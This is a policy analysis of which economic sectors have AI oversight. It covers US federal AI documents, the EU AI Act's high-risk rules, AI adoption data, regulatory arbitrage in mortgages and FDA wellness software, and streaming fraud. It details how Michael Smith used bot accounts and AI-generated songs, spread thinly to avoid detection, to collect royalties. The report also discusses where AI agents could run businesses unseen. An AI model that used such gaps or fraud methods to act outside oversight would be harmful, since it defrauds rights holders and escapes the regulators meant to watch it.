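The number of AI documents that deal with each sector gives another measure of official attention. In September 2026, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published a count made with the research group MIT FutureTech. They took 684 US federal documents about AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document for its coverage of 14 sectors and 24 risks.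 A document covered a sector in detail if it set out clear measures, controls or obligations, typically in several sentences. These are the results for 12 of the sectors:

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Share with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 392 | 269 | 69% |
| National security | 415 | 282 | 68% |
| Information | 310 | 139 | 45% |
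| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 | 39% |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 145 | 56 | 39% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 47 | 12 | 26% |
| Education | 220 | 52 | 24% |
| Property and leasing | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Professional and technical services | 192 | 27 | 14% |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Management and support services | 36 | 0 | 0% |

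The federal government has mostly written about its own use of AI. The businesses at the bottom of the table, including hotels, repair shops, cleaning firms and office services, also have few of the five monitoring channels.

Some of the categories are too broad to show which businesses get attention. Airlines, power companies and shops all count as trade, transport and utilities, although airlines need FAA approval for their aircraft and shops need no such approval for their software. "Arts, entertainment and recreation" mainly covers live events, venues and leisure facilities. Game publishers and film studios belong to the information sector, along with telecoms and data processing companies, so that sector's 139 detailed documents aren't evidence that anyone has written detailed rules for games.

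Some risks are also nearly absent from the documents. Only nine of the 684 mention the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, and one covers them in detail. AI's potential to concentrate power and wealth is mentioned in 21 and covered in detail in one. Of the risks on the list, these two are the closest to the possibility of someone using AI agents to build up resources unnoticed.

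### Why finance has the largest shortfall

Hung and colleagues compared this coverage with the views of 272 experts who took part in a three-round survey in late 2025. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Finance received a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Although finance is closely supervised, it had the largest gap between vulnerability and the share of documents that mention it.

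The method explains much of this. For each risk, the researchers converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

Experts gave finance a 5 for fraud and scams, which becomes 1 on the new scale. Twenty per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The researchers combined the gaps for all 24 risks using a root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large gaps.

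A sector that experts rated 3 would have a gap of only 0.50 even if no document mentioned it. Hotels could therefore be missing from every federal AI document and still have a smaller gap than finance.

A second version of the score also accounts for how detailed the coverage is. It replaces the share of documents with the geometric mean of that share and an adjusted measure of how many give detailed coverage. If 39 per cent of the documents linking finance with fraud were detailed, as in the sector overall, finance's gap for fraud would fall from 0.80 to about 0.70. Finance and health still have the largest shortfalls in this version.

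The scores could help a government decide where AI might do the most damage relative to the attention it receives. They are much less useful for finding unwatched sectors, because experts rated how exposed each sector is to harm, and a sector with little exposure can still be a good place to run a business unseen.

The study also can't show that any sector is ungoverned, as the paper acknowledges. The archive it used covers documents that directly address AI and usually leaves out general laws. It therefore omits banks' duty to report suspicious payments and ordinary laws on fraud, employment and product safety. It also omits state laws, including California's rules on companion chatbots.

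The count also gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a law in force, and a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive order. It ends before US bank regulators changed their guidance on models and AI later in 2026. Management and support services had no detailed AI documents. A cleaning firm must still pay the minimum wage and report serious injuries to its workers, but it has no general duty to report that an AI agent runs the business.

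### Rules for AI follow existing regulators

Evidence from other countries suggests why some sectors have AI rules and others don't. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines official rules, guidance, strategies and bills in places without a developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks.

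The researchers found 101 relevant instruments, 25 of which deal with a single sector. Those 25 contain 97 provisions in nine fields. Financial services has the most, with 21, followed by digital services with 17. Health has eight, and no education provisions met the researchers' criteria. The nine fields do not include property, retail or hospitality. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no sectoral instruments.

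Finance therefore leads this count, but it had the largest shortfall in the American study. Both results can hold because Schwab and colleagues counted provisions without subtracting them from a vulnerability rating. They also left out defence and national security, which appear in most of the American documents.

They attribute finance's lead to the supervision already in place. All five financial instruments are guidance or similar documents without the force of a statute, yet the researchers judged 15 of the 21 provisions enforceable in practice. A financial regulator already has a list of licensed firms, meets them regularly and can punish them for other failings. If it publishes guidance on AI, the firms can expect questions about it at the next meeting. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence.

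A government has no such shortcut for game studios or letting agents, because it would first have to find the firms and give some authority the power to question them. AI-specific monitoring is therefore harder to add in a sector that has no general monitoring. There is at least one partial exception, in Chile. An expert on Chilean regulation told the researchers that the national consumer agency had recommended openness about AI, and that commercial websites now disclose that their chatbots are AI, although companies resisted at first. A consumer agency can reach shops without licensing them, but here the information went to customers rather than to the agency.

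A country that relies on an existing regulator to oversee AI also relies on that regulator's reporting rules. According to Schwab and colleagues, an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger a report under those rules, however serious it is. South Korea has a general AI law, but the incident reporting duty they found there is in guidance for financial companies. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI, though two of these, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. No jurisdiction has a body that combines reports from different companies to look for a common cause.

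Israel has adapted an older system more successfully. Its anti-money-laundering authority told firms to file a suspicious activity report when a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes. Officials can then pick out the AI-related reports, which is difficult where banks don't have to report that an AI agent ordered a payment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, examined a UK government plan for existing regulators to apply five principles to AI. Its report, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), found that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to do this comprehensively. It named recruitment and employment, education, policing, central government departments, and unregulated private businesses such as retailers.

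A law firm working for the institute tested the plan on three imagined cases. In the first, an employer used AI to manage shifts. The firm thought regulators were unlikely to prevent harm, because the data protection and equality authorities had limited information, powers and staff. In the second, a lender used AI to analyse biometric data in a mortgage application. The financial regulator had a better chance of stepping in, and the applicant could complain to an ombudsman for free. In the third, a government chatbot advised people on benefits, and the firm thought preventive action was very unlikely.

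The mortgage applicant had the best protection, but would have found it especially hard to discover any harm the AI had caused. An ombudsman can only help people who know they have something to complain about. The analysis is now partly out of date, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions without human involvement, provided they offer safeguards such as a way to contest the result.

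### The uses that the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and places the strictest duties on those, whatever business the user is in, so it depends less on whether an industry already has a regulator. An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI must be either a regulated product itself or a safety component of one. The product law must also require an independent body to assess the product before sale. An annex to the Act lists 20 product safety laws, covering products such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment.

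The second is through the European Union's *Annex III*, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list names specific uses, such as filtering job applications, deciding university admissions and watching for cheating in exams. It includes AI that prices life or health insurance, but not car insurance. It also covers a system that helps a judge interpret the law, but not a similar system that a law firm uses for its own clients.

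Most of the entries concern decisions about individual people, and much commercial AI falls outside them. A hotel that uses AI to choose between job applicants has a high-risk system, but the list doesn't cover an AI agent that sets the hotel's room rates, buys its supplies and writes its advertising. Nor does it cover AI used to design games, value houses, recommend products or write software. The Act requires serious incidents to be reported only for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, so the hotel's AI purchasing agent could fail badly without anyone having to report it under the Act.

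Some systems in the eight areas also escape the main duties if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a minor preparatory task. A system that profiles individuals cannot use this exception. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, under draft European Commission guidelines, producing a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as a preparatory task. The draft defines employment broadly but critical infrastructure narrowly. AI that only helps a power network run more efficiently would not fall under critical infrastructure, because it does not directly protect the network's physical integrity.

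Providers that use the exception must still document their reasons, which an authority can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database under a shorter procedure introduced by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This gives officials some information about systems outside the strict regime, but the database mainly lists products and their makers. For example, it would include a recruitment tool without naming the private hotels that use it.

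The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a federation of European leasing companies, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance harder than expected.

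It also narrows the meaning of a safety component. AI now counts only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't count, even when it is part of a regulated product. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the maker describes the AI's purpose, which gives makers some room to relabel it.

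Machinery no longer falls under the main high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by August 2028. The EU had already left AI in aircraft mainly to aviation law. In both cases it relies on the regulator that knows the product, which makes sense for machines and aircraft but doesn't help sectors that have no such regulator.

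### Where businesses use AI

A gap in monitoring matters little in a sector that hardly uses AI. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses about their AI use every two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, 24.6 per cent of all US businesses used AI in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025. The share in health care and social assistance was 27.6 per cent, only a little above average despite the attention that the sector's AI devices receive.

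Adoption is much higher in some less closely watched industries. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census figures showing adoption above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Software companies usually need no licence and file no regular reports except tax returns and, if they are listed, accounts. Professional services are probably another important gap in oversight. Hung and colleagues cite OECD research from 2025 in which firms in information technology and professional services were more active in adopting AI than small and medium-sized hotels and restaurants. Yet only 14 per cent of the federal documents that mention professional and technical services contain detailed measures for them.

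Hotels, restaurants and personal services have even fewer detailed AI rules, but this gap is less urgent if most of these businesses still use little AI. The gap could widen before lawmakers respond. Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and the longest took 664 days.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question asked. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The Census sample includes many very small businesses, which use AI less. Willison charted the Bureau's figures by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) and found that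 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, so older figures are not comparable with newer ones.

The differences between industries are more informative than any one total, but these percentages still show little about how firms use AI. A software company whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents do most of the work. An industry with a low average can also have a few heavy users, because a single restaurant chain or property company run largely by agents would barely change the figure. The Census Bureau can tell a regulator that AI use is rising among publishers or hotels, but it cannot name the firms because it must keep individual answers confidential.

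## Does business move to where rules are weaker?

People who worry about regulatory arbitrage assume that when a government tightens the rules for one kind of firm, some of the business goes to firms with lighter rules. Economists have measured this most carefully in US mortgage lending, where it happened on a large scale. The evidence about AI is much thinner. Most of it is either single cases or rules that give companies a reason to move, with no count of how many do.

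### How mortgages left the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks lost much of the mortgage market to shadow banks, lenders that take no deposits and so escape most banking rules. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, to about half. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how much of this growth came from stricter rules for banks and how much from shadow banks' better technology.

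Their main data came from the forms that most US mortgage lenders must file for each application, which list the lender, the amount and the location. They added loan records from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy and guarantee mortgages.

To isolate the effect of regulation, the researchers compared counties, using four changes that affected some banks much more than others. Capital requirements rose, and a new rule made it expensive for banks to hold mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect a loan's payments for a fee. Some banks faced lawsuits over their earlier lending. In 2011, the government also closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and moved many of its lenders to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

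The economists used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that shadow banks' share rises from 30 to 50 per cent in a county whose banks were hit hard by one of these changes, and from 30 to 42 per cent in a county whose banks were not. Because both counties had the same national economy and the same new lending websites, the economists would subtract the 12-point rise from the 20-point rise and attribute the remaining 8 points to regulation. In all four tests, banks cut lending more where they were more constrained, and shadow banks replaced part of that lending.

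To examine the role of technology, the study compared "fintech" lenders such as Quicken Loans, which handle nearly the whole application online, with other shadow banks. Both groups face similar rules, so banking regulation can't easily explain differences between them. Fintech lenders grew especially fast even though they charged a premium of 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points, or roughly $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Their customers seem to have been paying for convenience.

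These comparisons don't show how much each cause contributed to the national growth, so the researchers built a model to estimate it. In the model, borrowers choose a lender by price and convenience, and lenders differ in their funding costs, service and regulatory burden. The researchers fitted the model to actual prices and market shares, then calculated what would have happened if only one factor had changed. Regulation accounted for roughly 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30 per cent.

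### How far the mortgage result reaches

The 60 per cent figure is less certain than the county comparisons because it depends on the model. An earlier draft attributed up to 55 per cent to regulation and 35 per cent to technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. The model also estimates the burden of regulation from how banks behaved, so a bank that stopped making risky loans because it had lost money in the crisis could look like one that regulation had driven away.

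A bigger problem in applying the result to AI is that the regulation studied mostly affected costs. Capital rules and lawsuits made lending more expensive or riskier for banks, and only the change of supervisor affected who was watching them. The study is therefore good evidence that business moves when rules raise costs, but weak evidence that firms move to avoid being observed.

Shadow banks still had some oversight. They needed state licences and filed the same application forms as banks, which let the researchers count their loans. If business moved to a sector where firms file no such forms, nobody could repeat the study there.

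The mortgage market also made switching unusually easy. A borrower gets much the same loan from either kind of lender, and fintech lenders could sell nearly all their loans with the backing of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lighter rules helped shadow banks, but these lenders also needed buyers for their loans. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same economists, found that shadow banks replaced banks in loans that are easy to sell, but much less in loans the lender has to fund itself. It also estimated that disruptions to the market for resold loans, such as central bank bond-buying, affect lending considerably more than changes in capital requirements do.

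### Health software sold as wellness

Health software bears more directly on AI, because many of these products now use it and a product's stated purpose largely decides which rules apply. In 2016 Congress removed software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion and applies a similar policy to low-risk physical products.

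If a product qualifies, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device at all. Nor will it enforce the duties to register the product, notify the agency before sale, follow manufacturing standards or report injuries. The guidance gives many examples of claims on either side of the line:

| What the product claims to do | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Promote relaxation or manage stress | Wellness |
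| Track sleep, work and exercise, which may help a person live well with anxiety | Wellness |
| Help treat an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy |
| Improve concentration or the capacity to learn | Wellness |
| Diagnose or treat autism with a computer game | Outside the wellness policy |
| Estimate blood pressure from the wrist for fitness, using validated values | Wellness |
| Measure blood pressure to manage a disease | Outside the wellness policy |

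Companies have a lot to gain by keeping a product in the wellness category. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) notes that going straight to market can change a product's cost, launch date and sales strategy. The new guidance also expands the category. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the category now expressly includes wearables that estimate values such as blood glucose and oxygen saturation without piercing the skin.

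The guidance does not mention AI. Its test for low risk is based on whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, as lasers and radiation can. A chatbot that gives a distressed person bad advice doesn't resemble any of the examples, although the last criterion is broad enough to include it.

Chatbots also fit poorly into a system based on stated purpose. The FDA looks at a product's interface and functions as well as its advertising, and a product doesn't qualify as a wellness product if it gives treatment guidance meant to direct a patient's care. A chatbot sold for stress relief might give such guidance in one conversation and not in the next thousand. Without reports from the maker, the agency would be unlikely to find out.

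The FDA's guidance on software used by doctors, revised the same day, treats opaque AI systems the opposite way. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more of a "black box" their software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device. A developer with an opaque model may therefore have a reason to sell a wellness version directly to the public.

None of this shows how many companies have relabelled a product to avoid device rules. The FDA can't easily count them because it doesn't make wellness products register. In one well-documented dispute, the FDA warned the wearable maker Whoop in July 2025 that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, and Whoop replied that the feature was for wellness. Six months later, the FDA's new guidance listed a wrist-worn product that estimates blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product.

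The FDA can end its leniency towards gadgets by rewriting its guidance, but it has less freedom with software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the law excludes wellness software from device rules, so Congress would have to act to bring it back.

### A rule, a response and a wider rule

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a game in three steps. A government starts with a narrow rule that covers conduct inside its borders, because local rules are cheaper to enforce and usually work well enough. Each company then weighs the cost of complying against the cost of moving the activity to another country while still selling to the same customers. They call such a move "evasion", though it can be legal. If companies move, the government can tolerate it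 or widen the rule to cover what they do abroad.

The game between a government and companies can end in four ways: the government decides not to regulate, companies comply, some comply while others escape the rules, or companies leave the market. The outcome depends partly on what the companies sell. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad must still bring cars through a port where officials can seize them. Digital services are much easier to move. Google, for example, scanned books for its search service in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe.

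A government can close such a gap quickly by widening its rule. After a US court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that requires American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

The dispute over xAI's gas turbines shows the three steps at an AI company, although the rules concern air pollution. xAI partly complied by seeking permits for some of its 35 turbines in Memphis. It also moved part of the activity across the state line to Mississippi, where it installed as many as 27 more turbines, by Aguilar's count. The third step would be the disputed January 2026 federal rule, if it does require permits for such turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Southern Environmental Law Center have sued under the Clean Air Act.

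The case is an imperfect example, because the Clean Air Act already applied in both states and officials just used it differently. But it shows why avoiding a rule for a short time can be worthwhile. Even if xAI loses, it will have had months of extra power while competitors waited for theirs. It also shows that large equipment limits what a company can hide, since people living nearby noticed the turbines.

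The EU tried to skip the middle step by applying its AI Act to foreign companies from the beginning. A developer can't avoid the Act by moving its office, but it can keep a product out of Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report in ProMarket that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. At the time, both companies complained largely about other EU laws, on data protection and competition. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. Those developers have an interest in lighter rules, and delaying a launch doesn't mean they moved their business elsewhere.

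The EU postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed some definitions rather than widening its rules in response. The FDA similarly relaxed its position on blood pressure estimates after its dispute with Whoop. Companies can often get a lighter rule without moving, and a believable threat to leave may be enough. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of California, where technology companies appealed to the innovation race when they pressed the governor to veto a 2024 AI safety bill. Wu (2025) argues that the industry in both the United States and China exploits differences between local governments to advance its interests.

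This model concerns moves between countries. When an activity moves between sectors within one country, such as from banks to game studios, the government already has authority over both. To extend its rule to the studios, however, it needs to know that the activity has moved, which is difficult if the studios report nothing.

### What holds firms in place

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, even among companies with digital products, partly because firms expect governments to respond and partly because regulation often gives firms something they want.

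The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Their makers accepted its oversight, and in return they can tell hospitals that the product detects a disease. If they sold it as a wellness product, they couldn't make that claim and would lose most of those customers. A bank's licence is similarly valuable because it allows the bank to take insured deposits, a cheap source of money. The bank can't use that advantage in an unlicensed business.

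Skilled staff are hard to move as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco even though California has imposed safety and transparency duties on them. A company that moves for lighter rules may also see those rules tightened. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues saw the United States as a possible destination for AI companies seeking permissive rules, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. California adopted its duties later that year, and New York has adopted similar ones.

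Close supervision does not seem to keep AI out of an industry either. Banks and trading firms were early users of machine learning for fraud detection and trading, and health care businesses now use AI slightly more than the average US business. Adoption is much higher among software companies, which face little monitoring, but that could be because AI is good at writing software.

A firm may also earn less in a less watched sector. Suppose a trading firm uses AI to make $11 million a year and spends $1 million on compliance. With the same staff and systems, it could make $6 million from games with no compliance costs. Even if moving were free, it would raise the firm's profit only if compliance costs in trading rose above $5 million. This is a strong argument against expecting established firms to change industries because of monitoring alone. The argument is weaker for an owner who values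 secrecy for its own sake and would give up income for it. The mortgage study can't show how common such owners are, because it describes lenders looking for profit.

### Firms that move and firms that start outside

Business can leave a regulated group of firms even if no firm leaves. Banks generally made fewer loans rather than becoming shadow banks, and borrowers went to lenders such as Quicken Loans that had never been banks. Banks also transferred some existing business directly to non-banks. In the second quarter of 2013, as the stricter treatment of servicing rights approached, they transferred the rights on more than 3 million loans, seven times as many as in the previous quarter.

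A regulator that looked only for banks giving up their licences would have missed most of this. It would have needed to track loans across both kinds of lender. AI chatbots that give financial advice raise the same difficulty, because their makers started outside financial regulation and have no licence to give up.

Customers, licences and staff help keep an established firm where it is, but someone founding a company around AI agents has no customers or licence and few staff, so they can choose a sector with little monitoring from the start. This usually isn't arbitrage, because a founder who picks games over finance has chosen a different business rather than the same one under lighter rules. The mortgage results don't predict how many founders will make this choice.

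The EU may soon provide a direct test of whether AI products move to where rules are weaker. From December 2027, its high-risk duties will apply to AI that prices life insurance but not to AI that prices car insurance. Researchers could compare how many companies enter each market before and after that date, as Buchak and colleagues compared counties. The EU's database of high-risk systems won't list the car insurance products, so researchers would need to find them another way.

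## What goes unseen in entertainment?

Several kinds of entertainment business have few reporting duties, including record labels, game studios and art galleries. Many still keep detailed records. Streaming services log every play and game companies log every trade, mainly for their own purposes. The best test of how well such private records work is a fraud in which one musician kept collecting royalties on AI-generated songs for years after companies first suspected him.

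### How a play becomes a payment

Independent musicians generally can't deliver songs directly to Spotify or Apple Music. They use a distributor, which sends their recordings to the streaming services and passes on the earnings, less a fee. Each play earns one royalty for the recording and another for the underlying song. The services pay the recording royalty through distributors and record companies. In the United States, they pay the song royalty through collecting bodies, including the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the US Copyright Office designated for the task and that began operating in 2021.

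Music streaming services set aside a share of their revenue for rights holders and divide it according to plays. Suppose a service takes in $100 million in a month and owes rights holders 70 per cent of it. If automated accounts produce 1 per cent of the plays, their owner collects $700,000. The service pays out $70 million either way, so the loss is spread across all the other musicians and songwriters, in amounts that few of them would notice.

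Public bodies see parts of the music royalty system. Companies that pay royalties in the US report each recipient's yearly total to the tax authority, the Copyright Office reviews the work of the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), and federal courts supervise the two largest performance rights organisations, ASCAP and BMI, to protect competition. But no public regulator routinely learns whether the plays were genuine, who controlled the listening accounts or whether AI made the music.

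### The Michael Smith case

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play music he owned. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), gives the fullest account of his method. Smith later pleaded guilty to one of its three counts, so some of the details remain allegations. He had up to 10,000 active accounts at a time, in invented names. He paid people to type in the sign-up details, and software then played his songs continuously.

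In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the operation could earn. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, and he assumed an average royalty of half a cent:

1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

By this estimate each account would earn about $97 a month. A family plan for six people then cost about $15, or $2.50 a person. One account could send Smith nearly forty times its own subscription, because heavy use gave it a larger share of a pool that other subscribers had mostly paid for. In 2021 SoundCloud introduced a different system for some artists, in which each subscriber's money goes only to the musicians that person plays, so an automated account can't bring in more than it costs.

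Smith owned too few songs to spread his plays thinly. If he had spread 661,440 daily plays over 25 songs, each would have had more than 26,000, and he complained in a 2019 email that services took a song down when it got too many plays. From 2018 the chief executive of an AI music company and a promoter helped him solve this problem. Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company supplied between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15 per cent of the streaming revenue. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles and artist names.

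He eventually had hundreds of thousands of AI songs. Assuming 200,000 songs and an even spread, the calculation becomes:

661,440 ÷ 200,000 = about 3.3 plays a day for each song

A song with three plays a day does not look suspicious. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* places the 661,440 figure at the peak of the operation, but Smith wrote it down a year before he began using AI songs, and the totals grew much larger. In April 2023 his tracks had 80.9 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music alone, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million by the same measure. Spread over 200,000 songs, Smith's total was only about 13 plays a day each. Checking songs one at a time would have revealed very little, but adding up the plays by owner would have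 shown an unknown musician with nearly nine times Swift's plays from family plans.

The indictment put the proceeds at more than $10 million, and Smith boasted in February 2024 of $12 million since 2019. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He agreed to forfeit a smaller sum, $8,091,843.64, and on 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison followed by two years of supervised release, as Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) reported.

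Such prosecutions are rare. This was the first in the US, and Music Business Worldwide mentions one other, in Denmark, where a man used automated plays on 689 tracks. A Danish appeal court raised his sentence from 18 to 24 months in 2025 after finding the fraud was larger than the trial had established.

### Who noticed, and why the payments continued

Companies suspected Smith almost from the start. Vice's *North Carolina Man Must Pay Back the Millions He Acquired* reports that streaming services flagged an album he made in 2017 with a friend, Jonathan Hay, and that it disappeared from notice after a week. The later dates here come from the indictment.

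| Date | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Streaming services | They flagged the album for fraud |
| March 2018 | A distributor in Manhattan | It warned Smith that one song fitted the usual pattern of abuse; he denied any intention of fraud and asked it to release the song anyway |
| October 2018 | The same distributor, after reports from several services | It told Smith that it planned to remove all his releases; he called this "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal |
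| March 2019 | A streaming service | It concluded that Smith had faked plays and told another of his distributors; he demanded proof and asked for his music back |
| March and April 2023 | The MLC | It stopped his royalties and questioned him; his representatives insisted that he had written the songs himself |
| September 2024 | Federal prosecutors | They charged him |

The 2018 complaints were probably about Smith's older music, because he had barely started playing AI songs when the distributor sent its second warning. Even so, they pointed to the right man six years before his arrest.

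Payments continued partly because no company controlled all of them. Smith used at least three distributors, and each could act only on the music it handled. Novaknown found no evidence in the record that the first distributor carried out its plan to remove his releases. The MLC withheld its payments and said after the guilty plea that it had identified the fraud early. But it handles only one of the royalties due to songwriters, so it could not stop the streaming services from paying Smith for the recordings.

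The companies also had limited reasons to pursue Smith. A streaming service pays out much the same total whether plays are real or fake, and it received subscription fees from his accounts. A distributor that takes a commission earns more when its customer does. Both would lose the trust of honest musicians if fraud became obvious, which gives them a real reason to remove the worst cases but less reason to spend months finding out who was behind them.

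The companies also didn't have to report their suspicions to the authorities. A bank with similar suspicions would have had to file a suspicious activity report, while a distributor could remove a song and do nothing more. Smith's money did pass through firms with stricter duties. He moved $1.3 million of royalties through a company bank account to a financial firm that issued debit cards for employees who did not exist, and he used the cards to pay for his listening accounts. Because suspicious activity reports are confidential, the public record doesn't show whether the bank or the card firm filed one. Regular payments from distributors to a music company would have looked normal to the bank.

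Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people were more likely to manipulate plays because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". The alliance had an interest in a severe sentence. Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years, while Smith's lawyers sought no prison time, arguing in part that the scheme hardly affected any individual artist.

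Streaming companies have since closed some of the gaps. Services and distributors founded the alliance in 2023 to share information about suspected fraud, which could make it harder for someone to move from one distributor to the next. In 2024, Spotify began charging distributors and labels for tracks with flagrantly artificial plays and stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year. Smith's songs each got three plays a day spread over four services, so they would have fallen well short of that threshold.

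### How much AI music is there now?

Deezer, a French streaming service, is unusual in publishing figures on AI-made music. It counted about 10,000 AI songs arriving each day in early 2025 and up to 60,000 a day by early 2026. It judged about 85 per cent of plays on these songs fraudulent, compared with about 8 per cent of plays across its whole catalogue in 2025.

Few listeners choose AI songs, so a handful of operators with automated accounts could produce most of the plays. The 85 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that most people who upload AI songs are committing fraud. The figures also depend on Deezer's own detection tools, which it has begun selling, and no public body checks the figures. They are good evidence that AI uploads have grown very quickly, but weaker evidence of how much money fraudsters make.

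Pye's *Apple Music Has Flagged 2B Fraudulent Streams. Here's What I Actually See* values the 2 billion fraudulent plays that Apple Music found at nearly $17 million, or 0.85 cents each. In April 2023, Smith's accounts alone were producing plays on YouTube Music at a rate of almost a billion a year. If other operators work on a similar scale, a small number of people could account for Apple's total, though neither company can count the fraud it fails to detect.

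None of these figures covers lawful income from AI music. Suppose a company earns the same $8 million as Smith from songs that its AI agents write and real people enjoy. The company has broken no rule against fake plays, so the streaming services have no reason to investigate it. The tax authority would learn of the royalties, but not that AI agents wrote the songs.

### Items in video games

Players of the shooting game *Counter-Strike* collect decorative weapon designs called skins, some of which sell for thousands of dollars. Valve, the game's publisher, runs a market where players can sell skins for credit in its online shop. Valve doesn't exchange that credit for cash, but outside websites let players sell skins for money.

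Criminals can use the trade in video game items to turn stolen card details into cash. In October 2019 Valve announced that nearly all the traded "keys", which players buy to open boxes of skins, probably came from fraud, and it stopped players from trading newly bought ones. Valve found the problem and chose the remedy itself, and it did not need a regulator's approval or have to publish the evidence behind its estimate.

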